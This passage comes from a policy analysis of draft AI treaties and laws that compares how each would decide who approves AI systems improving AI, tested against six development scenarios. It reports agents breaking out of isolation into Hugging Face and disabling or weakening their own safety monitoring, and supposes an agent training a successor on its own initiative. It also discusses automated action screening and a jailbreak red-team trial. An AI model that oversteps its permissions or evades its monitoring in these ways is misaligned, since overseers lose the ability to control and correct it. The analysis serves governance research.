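MIRI replies that the research restrictions are meant to stop anyone from finding such methods, and that the central body can lower the limits if somebody finds one anyway. Lower limits would be harder to enforce, however. MIRI expects data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but thinks that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. It accepts that enforcement could become substantially harder if researchers developed a kind of AI that needed fewer specialized chips. The treaty's approvers can therefore control self-improvement only while it needs many specialized chips,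 and keeping it that way depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

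## Draft agreements that permit development until an assessor objects, or suspend it for a set time

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an agency or a pair of inspectors can refuse a medium-sized training run before it starts. This is prior authorization, which most countries also use to regulate new medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for applying it to advanced AI. Developers follow a fairly standard sequence of stages, so a regulator has obvious points at which to step in. Companies also know far more about their models than officials do, and needing a permit gives them a reason to share what they know.

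Some proposals would instead let developers continue until an assessor finds the risk unacceptable. Others would suspend work above some limit for a set period, during which a new body would draw up conditions for resuming.

### Who waits for whom

Suppose a company wants its AI agents to start training a successor on 1 March, and officials need 90 days to judge whether this is safe. Under prior authorization, the agents can't start until 30 May. The company is the one that has to wait, so it will probably send the officials whatever they ask for.

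Under a trigger, the agents start on 1 March, and by 30 May the successor may be finished and helping to design the next model. The company gains from every week the officials take, while the public bears the risk. If the regulator is understaffed, models go through unexamined instead of waiting in a queue as they would under prior authorization.

An agreement that permits development until an assessor objects also shifts the burden of proof from the developer to the assessor. An assessor who cannot tell whether the successor system is dangerous would normally refuse a permit if one were required, but would have no grounds to object under this kind of agreement.

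Under a suspension, the officials' 90 days hardly matter, because nobody may start. The delay hurts everyone who would have benefited from better AI, as well as the companies. The most important question is what happens when the set time runs out. If the restrictions continue until governments agree to lift them, anyone who wants to resume has to win that agreement. If they lapse unless governments renew them, those who want to keep them have to secure the renewal, and a suspension could go from being the strictest of the three arrangements to the most permissive.

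### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In a November 2024 essay for Time, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed that countries including at least the United States and China agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The proposal built on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended, which take effect when an AI system shows a dangerous ability. In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, set out the main provisions of such an agreement, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

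The assessors are the national AI safety institutes. They would choose a compute threshold, for which Scholefield and colleagues suggest no figure, and decide how to calculate it. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

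A developer needs the institutes' approval for the timetable of these tests. If the institutes agreed to test every three months and a company's self-improving agents produced a new version every week, there would be about a dozen versions between tests, and each could have helped build the next.

Because the institutes control the calculation, they could include the computation used to run a model after training, which MIRI's limits do not count. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include it. If the institutes did include it, the treaty could cover a laboratory that trained little but ran thousands of AI systems as researchers.

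The wording is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But in the next sentence, a pause follows only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. It is unclear what an institute should do if it is neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. The second sentence is probably the one that applies, because only it states a consequence. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, also describes a pause that begins when the institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable.

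The original essay was closer to prior authorization in one respect. It would have let companies build more general AI if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. The 2025 provisions contain no such figure.

Under this reading the treaty depends on proof of danger, and current tests are poorly suited to providing it. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well, for example, but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. If Righetti is right, these tests would work better for prior authorization, because a developer could cite a model's failure as evidence of safety (unless the model was hiding its ability). Righetti recommends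 tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI help. But such a trial could take months, and development would continue in the meantime.

It is also unclear who orders the pause. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give the institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions require states to ensure the pause and give them ultimate responsibility for enforcing it. The two are consistent if the institutes make the finding and governments act on it. On that reading, a government that disliked a finding could break the treaty by doing nothing, and the institutes could not stop the company themselves.

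There is also no rule for disagreements between institutes. The most intrusive tests need security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. In that case, the American institute would in effect judge American companies, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. The Time essay argued that the institutes are independent because they are public bodies and most developers are private, but this does not make them independent of their own governments. China had no official institute when the paper came out, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research that identified five Chinese organisations with similar functions. Two of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, also develop models.

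The grounds for a pause are loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use, not self-improvement. "AI development" appears only in lists of abilities that evaluators might test for or that experts associate with loss of control. An institute could still pause a self-improving model if it concluded that people might lose control of it.

The pause would also apply only to development of the model that the institutes found too risky, whereas the essay's proposal would have halted any potentially unsafe training. If an institute paused a model because it was alarmingly good at AI research, the company would have to stop training it, but nothing in the provisions clearly stops the company from using the existing version to work on a different model. Scholefield and colleagues don't say how a pause would end.

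A trigger is attractive because people lose little if the danger is distant. The essay argued that the treaty would not affect any AI system of the time, since all were far below the level at which humans might lose control. Eight months later, the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai were much less reassuring about existing systems. Under a trigger, whether any restrictions apply depends on how such a disagreement is resolved. For a similar reason, MIRI rejects merely keeping open the option of a later halt. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

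### Approvers in earlier proposals

Scholefield and colleagues identify eleven earlier proposals for international action on AI, all from 2023 or 2024. They compare thresholds, audits and legal forms, but do not count how many named an approver. Their descriptions suggest that few covered the question in much detail.

In many of the proposals, test results determine whether a developer may continue, but it is unclear who would assess the results and decide. One proposal, by Robert Trager and others, would require companies to obtain a licence to train models above a compute threshold, but the review does not identify who would issue the licence. Others would allow only a single international laboratory to develop the most powerful models, but do not necessarily establish who could approve that work.

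At least two of the eleven name an approver in their own texts. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency whose tasks include granting approvals. The review mentions the agency but not this power. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would have a council authorize the work of a joint laboratory.

### A five-year limit

Most proposed AI treaties focus on restrictions and include little about how those restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly covered states that wanted to leave early.

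Finke recommends an agreement for an imagined scenario but does not draft a treaty text. In the scenario, China and the members of NATO agree to limit the computation that anyone may use to train an AI, much as in MIRI's treaty. The agreement ends after five years, during which the signatories set up a new organization that proposes "relaxation conditions" for raising the limit. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties cannot agree on them after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or terminate it.

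The organization would determine whether the agreed conditions had been met, but it would not have the final word on what they were. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI more than others, and wants them all to accept the conditions so that these are neither too lax nor too strict. Each favourable finding would raise the limit for every developer at once. A company would then need no further consent for its agents to train a successor within the new limit.

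Finke does not specify what happens if the parties can agree neither on the conditions nor on an extension. The agreement is supposed to end after five years, so presumably it would lapse. One government could then end the limit by refusing to agree to either. Finke suggests that the agreement of only some signatories might be enough, which would remove this veto but leave the others subject to conditions they had rejected. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving MIRI's agreement unlimited duration, but this makes it harder to end.

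The conditions would be hard to write. One candidate is a test in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours in total attacking a protected model, and none of them broke its defences on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first test would have raised the limit, but one based on the second would not.

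Finke also considers relaxing the limit only if there have been no accidents or misuse. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose, and a period without incidents under the limit would provide little evidence about the more powerful models that would follow.

Finke's limit would not fully suspend self-improvement. Finke accepts that AI would continue to improve under the limit through better data and algorithms, and does not assume restrictions on research like MIRI's. A company's AI agents could therefore spend five years looking for better training methods without anyone's approval. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, over that period. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve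 what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. After a two-year extension, the factor would be almost 2,200. Progress might be slower if researchers could not test their ideas in large runs, but the AI agents doing the research might speed it up.

In discussing fixed time limits, Finke points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also use the time to prepare. By the last day, they could have much better methods and large data centres ready to use them.

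A government could leave before then with four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, so signatories would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. If construction became faster, the notice period would need to be shorter by the same reasoning. Scher and colleagues expect 12 months' notice. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country capable of developing frontier AI had signed, partly because of the controversy when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

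Finke thinks a restriction based on dangerous abilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need conditions for relaxing it, because it would target the risk directly instead of using computation as a stand-in. The Beijing red lines are roughly this kind of restriction. Finke still prefers a limit that inspectors can verify, because nobody has found a way to define ability levels that developers could not game.

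### When the approver also builds AI

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would let an international agency lift a ban if its own research supported doing so. The draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the computation they need. Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits.

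Its first article defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI methods that makes advanced AI cheaper or quicker to develop, or more capable. Agents working on their own successors would produce almost exactly this. But none of the treaty's obligations uses the term, so no one needs permission to make an algorithmic improvement. Instead, governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold for the ban, partly to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year, governments would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually to keep the same level of ability out of reach.

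The parties would also negotiate to create an agency that enforces the treaty, researches very powerful AI and adjusts the thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that "they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" most naturally means the agency's own researchers, so the agency would be relying on its own staff for the evidence. This has the same weakness as letting a company's head of research approve its agents' work, except that no regulator oversees the agency.

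*Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, would have a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, enforce the cap. According to Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, only this institution would be authorized to train models above a certain amount of computation. MAGIC would therefore be exempt from the limit it enforced on everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, expressly reject any exemption for an international research institute.

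The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges also has a joint laboratory but keeps the approver separate. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by a Canadian think tank, propose a broad treaty with a more detailed protocol on safety. The protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk to global public safety | Who may develop the system |
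|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only the joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

A scientific commission would assess the risks, a political council would set the boundaries between tiers, and a separate agency would set standards and monitor compliance. The laboratory could develop and run systems above the limit for licensed developers only "where authorized by the council on recommendation of the agency", and when the potential global benefits justified it. The laboratory's staff therefore could not approve their own projects, although the council would also consider their recommendations.

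One clause forbids states to allow AI that poses an unacceptable risk "unless authorized to do so by the international community". This is hard to reconcile with the fourth tier, under which nobody may develop such a system until it can be made safer. A government could cite the clause to argue that international consent can replace adequate safeguards. Cass-Beggs and colleagues probably did not intend this exception, since their explanation of the tier allows development only after the risk has fallen to a tolerable level.

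Cass-Beggs and colleagues warn that AI research assistants could set off a feedback loop of accelerating progress, but the protocol has no separate rule for self-improvement and regulates projects by the tier of the resulting system. A licensed company could let its agents design a successor as long as the successor stayed in the second tier, though nobody could be sure before training that it would. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious estimates when scientists disagree, which would push more of these projects into the joint laboratory. There, the council would have to decide whether authorizing one model also covered any successors that model built.

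## Six development decisions tested against each text

A rule about AI improving AI would have affected few of engineers' decisions when they typed most of their own code. By late 2026, it would affect daily work at leading AI companies. Two of these, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures on how much of their research AI does.

### How AI research is done in late 2026

In October Anthropic told investors that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

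Models have also become good at running experiments that people have designed. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

Anthropic has also tried to measure who chooses what to research. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that the company estimated Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic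 had its own models rate the work for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate therefore depends on how well Claude can tell who made the decisions, which outsiders would find hard to check.

Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research. That share and the share Claude led add up to more than 100%, so people must have had a part in most of the work Claude led. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

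OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents were still contributing less than the people.

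OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still choose what to work on, which findings to build on, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Under most of the proposed rules, an approver would make these decisions, which the company at present makes for itself. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training work while it improved security.

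People decide much less at lower levels. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It screened more than a billion actions that month and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. At one second each, a person would need almost 32 years to review a billion actions, so software must do nearly all of the screening.

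### The verdicts

We assume that a company trains large general-purpose models in a country that has adopted each text in turn. For the British bill, we also assume that the Home Secretary has made the regulations that activate the ban on automated research. MIRI's treaty is the November 2025 version. ControlAI's 2025 briefs stand in for *A Narrow Path* and repeat its ban on AIs improving AIs.

"Own approval" means the company can go ahead without outside consent, even if a staff member has to sign. "Unclear" means the text does not settle the question.

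| Decision | Beijing statement | Global Call's example | ControlAI's 2025 briefs | British bill | MIRI's treaty | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer merges an AI-written change to training code | Own approval: a human approves and assists | Own approval: a human authorizes it | Prohibited if read literally: no AIs improving AIs | Own approval: the engineer is a "natural person" | Own approval to write it; outside approval to use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP | Own approval: no rule on code |
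| A chief executive signs one approval for a year of automated research | Unclear: "assistance" has no definition | Own approval: one authorization is enough | Prohibited: no approval clause | Prohibited, unless the plan already fixes the designs and methods | Outside approval for each run above 10^22 FLOP; some research prohibited | Own approval, until an institute finds an unacceptable risk |
| An agent with a general instruction starts training its successor | Prohibited: no "explicit" approval | Unclear: no mention of successors | Prohibited: AIs may not develop other AIs | Prohibited if the company meant agents to work this way | Outside approval above 10^22 FLOP; prohibited above 10^24 | Own approval, until an institute finds an unacceptable risk |
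| Automated research finds large efficiency gains in small runs | Own approval: no compute threshold | Own approval: no compute threshold | Prohibited, even below the thresholds | Own approval of each material stage | Probably prohibited: restrictions on research | Own approval: tests apply only above the threshold |
| The company uses an improved model only internally | Own approval: covers "developed or deployed systems" | Own approval: covers "development and deployment" | Outside approval: licence to train above 10^25 FLOP | Own approval: no separate rule for internal use | Outside approval to train above 10^22 FLOP, none to use | Own approval, with tests during development |
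| The work moves to a state outside the treaty or law | Own approval: the red line is the same everywhere | Own approval: a treaty would bind only its parties | Unclear: no rule on work abroad | Own approval: no offence if wholly abroad | No duty to seek approval, but the parties may stop the work | Own approval: binds only its parties |

The texts nearly agree about the engineer and differ most about the year-long approval, the agent's successor and the small runs.

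### The engineer's merge

If an engineer asks a model for a faster way to load training data, then reads the code and merges it, the engineer has both approved the change and helped to make it. This satisfies even the Beijing statement, which requires both approval and assistance. Under MIRI's treaty, the American and Chinese inspectors would see the new code only when the company wanted to use it in a training run large enough to need their signatures.

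ControlAI's briefs are the exception, because they forbid AI systems to "improve or develop other AI systems" no matter who consents. If a regulator applied this literally and did not exempt coding assistants, a company where AI writes over 90% of the code would have to stop nearly all the programming that goes into new models.

Merging code is an explicit act, but it shows little about how carefully the engineer read the change. Suppose that in 2024 a reviewer needed 20 minutes to read one engineer's daily output. At the same speed, 45 times as much code would take 15 hours. The Decoder connects this review bottleneck with Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the remaining parts. As agents get faster, a company gains more by having another AI review their code. If that AI also merged the code, no human would have approved the change.

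The British bill might still permit this. It requires a person's approval before each "material stage of direction or design", and a slightly faster data loader is probably not a material stage. A manager who had approved the wider project could also argue that the approval covered small changes within it. The Beijing statement has no exception for minor changes, so its signatories would need either a person to approve every merge or a sensible definition of what counts as an improvement.

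### One signature for a year

On 1 January, the chief executive signs a memo that reads, "Our agents may research, train and test improved models until 31 December." If the agents worked at the rate Anthropic reported for August, they would make about twelve billion decisions under the memo.

This decision would comply with the example red line in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It might violate the Beijing statement, which also requires a human to assist, unless supplying chips and a goal counts as assistance.

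ControlAI's draft British bill requires a person to approve the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research "in advance of each material stage". The company's lawyers could argue that, read literally, this allows a memo signed on 1 January, because it comes before every stage that follows. But the person signing it could not approve a training method that an agent will invent in June.

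A more detailed memo could pass. If it listed forty experiments and the method for each, and the agents ran them as written, a person would have specified everything beforehand. The agents would also lack "material autonomy", since they would have had no influence over the methods. The bill therefore allows a company to approve a fixed programme all at once, but not to let the agents choose it.

The chief executive would have a personal reason to be careful, because a court sentencing someone for automated research would have to consider whether the offender had executive or senior decision-making authority over it. A signed memo would be good evidence of that authority.

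Under ControlAI's briefs and MIRI's treaty, the chief executive's signature does not count as approval. But the briefs also give blanket approval to minor upgrades, and the treaty gives it to minor changes to training. These approvals are safer than the memo in two respects. The approver does not profit from the research, and the approval covers a described kind of change instead of any change made before a certain date.

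Blanket approval can be reasonable. A research director might allow agents to run 500 experiments on filtering training data, each using no more than 10^20 FLOP, and require them to stop if the model's score on a hacking test rose by more than five points. The director could roughly foresee the worst outcome, and so would know what they were approving. The same is not true of the January memo. But neither the Global Call nor the Beijing statement requires a compute limit, a stopping point or an expiry date, so the two approvals would count equally under either text.

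OpenAI's account of its own plans sets a higher standard than either text. It says that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". A memo from a chief executive is not a democratic choice, but OpenAI does not propose requiring anyone outside the company to sign it as well.

### An agent starts training its successor

Now suppose there is no memo. A researcher tells an agent to raise the model's mathematics score as far as it can in a month and gives it a computing budget. After a week, the agent concludes that it can't raise the present model's score much further and starts training a new model. The researcher had neither mentioned a new model nor ruled one out.

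The agent might treat the instruction as implied approval, reasoning that someone who asks for a result also accepts the usual means of getting it. A customer who asks a builder to fix the roof does not normally approve the ladder separately. But the same reasoning would let the builder replace the whole roof, which the customer might reasonably object to. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

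To be "explicit", approval must at a minimum name the act, as in "you may train a new model". On this reading, the agent in the example had no explicit approval, and the training crosses the Beijing red line. If any instruction put into words were enough, the researcher's instruction would count as explicit approval, and any goal would authorise any means of reaching it, which would make the word useless in the cases the clause is for.

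An approval that names only the act, such as training a successor, may still be too broad. A successor that inherits the agent's files and instructions could conclude that it may train a successor too. The researcher who agreed to the first step knew roughly what the present model could do, but could not have known this about a model that did not yet exist. An explicit approval should therefore name a particular run, with its size and purpose, and should not pass from one model to the next. Approval given afterwards should not count either. ControlAI requires approval "in advance", but IDAIS's Beijing wording does not mention timing.

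It would sometimes be unclear whether an instruction gave permission. If the agent may go ahead whenever an instruction could be read that way, the public bears the burden of the doubt. A rule that it must stop and ask would shift that burden to the company, whose researchers would spend more of the day answering questions. Only this second rule gives "explicit" any force, though companies will dislike it when each researcher already has several agents at work.

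Automatic screening like Anthropic's would help catch such a run, but it could not replace the approval, because an action can pass the screen without any person agreeing to it.

A company could also avoid relying on the agent's interpretation by locking its computers so that no training run can start until a person releases them. The most sensible reading of the Beijing condition of human "assistance" would require such a lock, which protects against misunderstandings much better than the word "explicit" does. The lock could still fail, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

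The other texts treat the example differently. The Global Call omits the Beijing extension to new systems, so it is unclear whether training a separate successor counts as an agent "improving itself". Under MIRI's treaty, the wording of the instruction doesn't matter. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs no approval as a training run, but both countries' inspectors must sign before a run of 10^23 FLOP starts. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the run could continue until an institute found the risk unacceptable.

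Under the British bill, the case would depend on what the company intended. The researcher specified the objective but not the method, so the agent was acting with material autonomy. If the company meant its agents to choose their own methods, a prosecutor could argue that it was intentionally doing automated research. If it had told them to ask before any training run and one did not, the prosecutor would have to prove recklessness. The court would then consider whether the risk was foreseeable, which a company would struggle to deny after OpenAI's report, and whether the company had ignored warnings.

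ControlAI's draft also gives the company a reason to report an unexpected training run. Within six months of the bill becoming law, the Home Secretary would have to set up a scheme so that people do not hide accidents for fear of prosecution. The scheme would protect only those who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence, so the company would need to have had them in place beforehand.

### Efficiency gains below the threshold

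In the next case, people approve everything. Agents spend six months on thousands of small experiments, all far below any compute threshold, and find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation. The company then uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken 9 × 10^24.

Some evidence suggests that progress of this general kind is already under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to help from AI.

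METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

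If methods improved twice as fast as in recent years, it would take about two years instead of four for a run of 10^22 FLOP to match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves now. This is only an illustration, because METR measured performance on tasks and not efficiency. But a government that reviewed its threshold every few years could easily update it too late.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not cover the small experiments, because the institutes test only models above the threshold. Finke's five-year limit on computation would not cover them either. The Beijing statement and the Global Call's organisers set no threshold for self-improvement, so the experiments would need a human's consent, which a manager could give. Under the British bill, the manager would have to consent before each material stage.

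ControlAI's briefs and MIRI's treaty would try to prevent the discovery. The briefs' prohibitions cover small models too, but nobody would apply for a licence for such small runs, so nothing would alert the regulator. MIRI's treaty would rely on its restrictions on research, but researchers seldom know beforehand which experiment will work. A search for better data filters might save 2% or 90%, and the company would learn which only after the agents had finished. MIRI would presumably want to classify the whole line of research by what it *could* produce, which would also stop a good deal of harmless work.

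Some people at the leading companies are looking for a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he also argued that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

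A limit on loss would constrain the company in the example, because its new model would have about the same loss as one trained with ten times the computation. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If the agents found their tenfold saving there, the loss would not change. Kaplan acknowledges that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for.

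Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would also adopt the limits individually and decide when it was ready to cross one, so the developer would still be the approver, though with a better measure. Governments could require an outside approver to use the same measure, but they would need a way to check the figures. Computation is easier to check. Wheatley reports that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and this is why draft treaties keep using it despite its gaps.

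### A model that never leaves the company

A company might avoid any rule that applies at release by keeping its best model for its own research and selling only weaker versions.

None of the six texts exempts internal use. IDAIS's Beijing statement covers "developed or deployed systems", and the Global Call's example refers to development as well as deployment. ControlAI wants its regulator to ensure that models are safe before, during and after development. MIRI would require inspectors to approve training, whatever the company plans to do with the result. The texts therefore have an advantage over laws that require permission only for release.

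The texts differ over what happens after training. Suppose inspectors approved a company's run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a customer service model. Under MIRI's text, the company could later use 30,000 copies of that model as researchers without new approval, although MIRI's restrictions would apply to what they studied. ControlAI's briefs would forbid the copies to improve other AI systems. The British bill would let them do so with a manager's approval before each material stage.

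People outside the company might never find out. Lorica points out that even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. This would be valuable oversight, but the company would not need the evaluators' approval before using a new model.

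ControlAI's bill would help more than most of the other texts here because it would let inspectors enter a company's offices on suspicion of an offence and test its systems themselves. They would need a tip to form that suspicion, and the bill would give employees a secure, anonymous channel for reporting offences and make it a crime to retaliate against them. But employees can report only what looks like an offence, and a company whose managers had signed off on every stage would not have committed the automated research offence.

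### Moving the work abroad

Finally, suppose the company moves its research to a country that has joined no treaty and passed no law on such work. The British bill would no longer apply if all the work took place abroad. The Home Secretary would still have to prepare plans for foreign projects that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, and report to parliament each year on cross-border evasion. The briefs contain no rule for this case. A treaty based on the Global Call would not bind the new host country either.

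Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A company that moved abroad would probably need less time than a local competitor because it would bring its staff, code and models.

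Their agreement therefore does not rely on the host country's consent. The parties would withhold AI chips and the equipment to make them, impose sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt the development of superintelligence if they had to. The company would have no duty to ask the inspectors for approval, and no way of getting it, yet the parties could still stop its work. It is uncertain whether they would do so over one company's training run, especially if both governments wanted good relations with the host country.

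Export controls would limit the company's large training runs much more than its small experiments. A company can copy a model's parameters to another country in hours, but shipping thousands of chips takes longer and leaves invoices. If the company's agents could make progress with the few chips already in the country, the controls might come too late.

The Beijing signatories would instead put pressure on the host country through its access to global markets. This could work well against a country that exported a lot and wanted to keep exporting. It would put little direct pressure on a company that had moved abroad to improve a model for its own use, because it would have nothing to sell until the research was finished.

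## Whether a red line should name its approver

In most of the six cases, a company could approve its own self-improvement under the Beijing statement or the Global Call's example, because the drafters of both left open whose approval counts. Someone who thinks this was a mistake could argue as follows:

1. A developer gains from approving its own work.
2. If a red line does not name an approver, the developer can be the approver.
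3. So the red line restrains the AI system but not the company.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is true of most companies most of the time. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One professor expected that once AI could run whole research projects, people would be the bottleneck and companies would "try to remove the humans".

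A company could do this without being reckless. Suppose two companies each think that self-improvement carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each would prefer that neither tried it. If one expects the other to go ahead, it would remove only part of the danger by holding back, and it might lose the market. Both could then approve self-improvement even though neither wanted it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse this kind of choice, in which each party decides whether to start while another is deciding too.

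Developers also have reasons to refuse, and OpenAI did pause some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company keeps most of the profit from a successful model, while the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster. This is a reason to require an approver from outside the company, because a clause that only named the chief executive would leave that conflict of interest in place. Outside approvers can have interests too, as a regulator would if its country's leaders wanted domestic companies to win.

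The second premise follows from the wording of the Beijing red line. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Several of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the dialogues.

A red line might be able to make approval more demanding without naming the approver. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a company can comply with the Beijing red line only if its people understand what they approve. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. The team must know the design thoroughly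 but need not explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If the team fails, it must stop work on that piece until it has fixed the problem.

These audits would do a lot to reduce rubber-stamping, but they would not change who approves. A research director could understand a plan perfectly and approve it because a competitor was ahead, so it still matters who the approver is.

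The conclusion goes too far, however. A bare human-approval rule still forbids AI systems from acting on their own. If an agent finishes an experiment at 2 a.m., the company must either pay night staff to approve the next training run or leave its computers idle. The rule also makes a person answerable. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

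How much naming an approver helps depends on what happens to a person who approves badly, and the Beijing signatories proposed no penalties for individuals. Approval can also require very little of the approver. On the scale that Anthropic used to rate Claude's part in its research, AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level request and a human supervises, corrects and approves the results. By definition, all the work that Claude led had a human approver, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require that person to understand the work. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

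A red line without a named approver limits how a company improves its AI, but not whether or how fast it does so.

### The case for leaving the approver open

A vaguer text can attract more signatures. The Chinese officials who welcomed the Beijing red lines might have been less enthusiastic if the clause had given a foreign inspector a veto. Later negotiators can cite signatures, but these are less useful if a company and a government each signed believing that the text gave them the decision.

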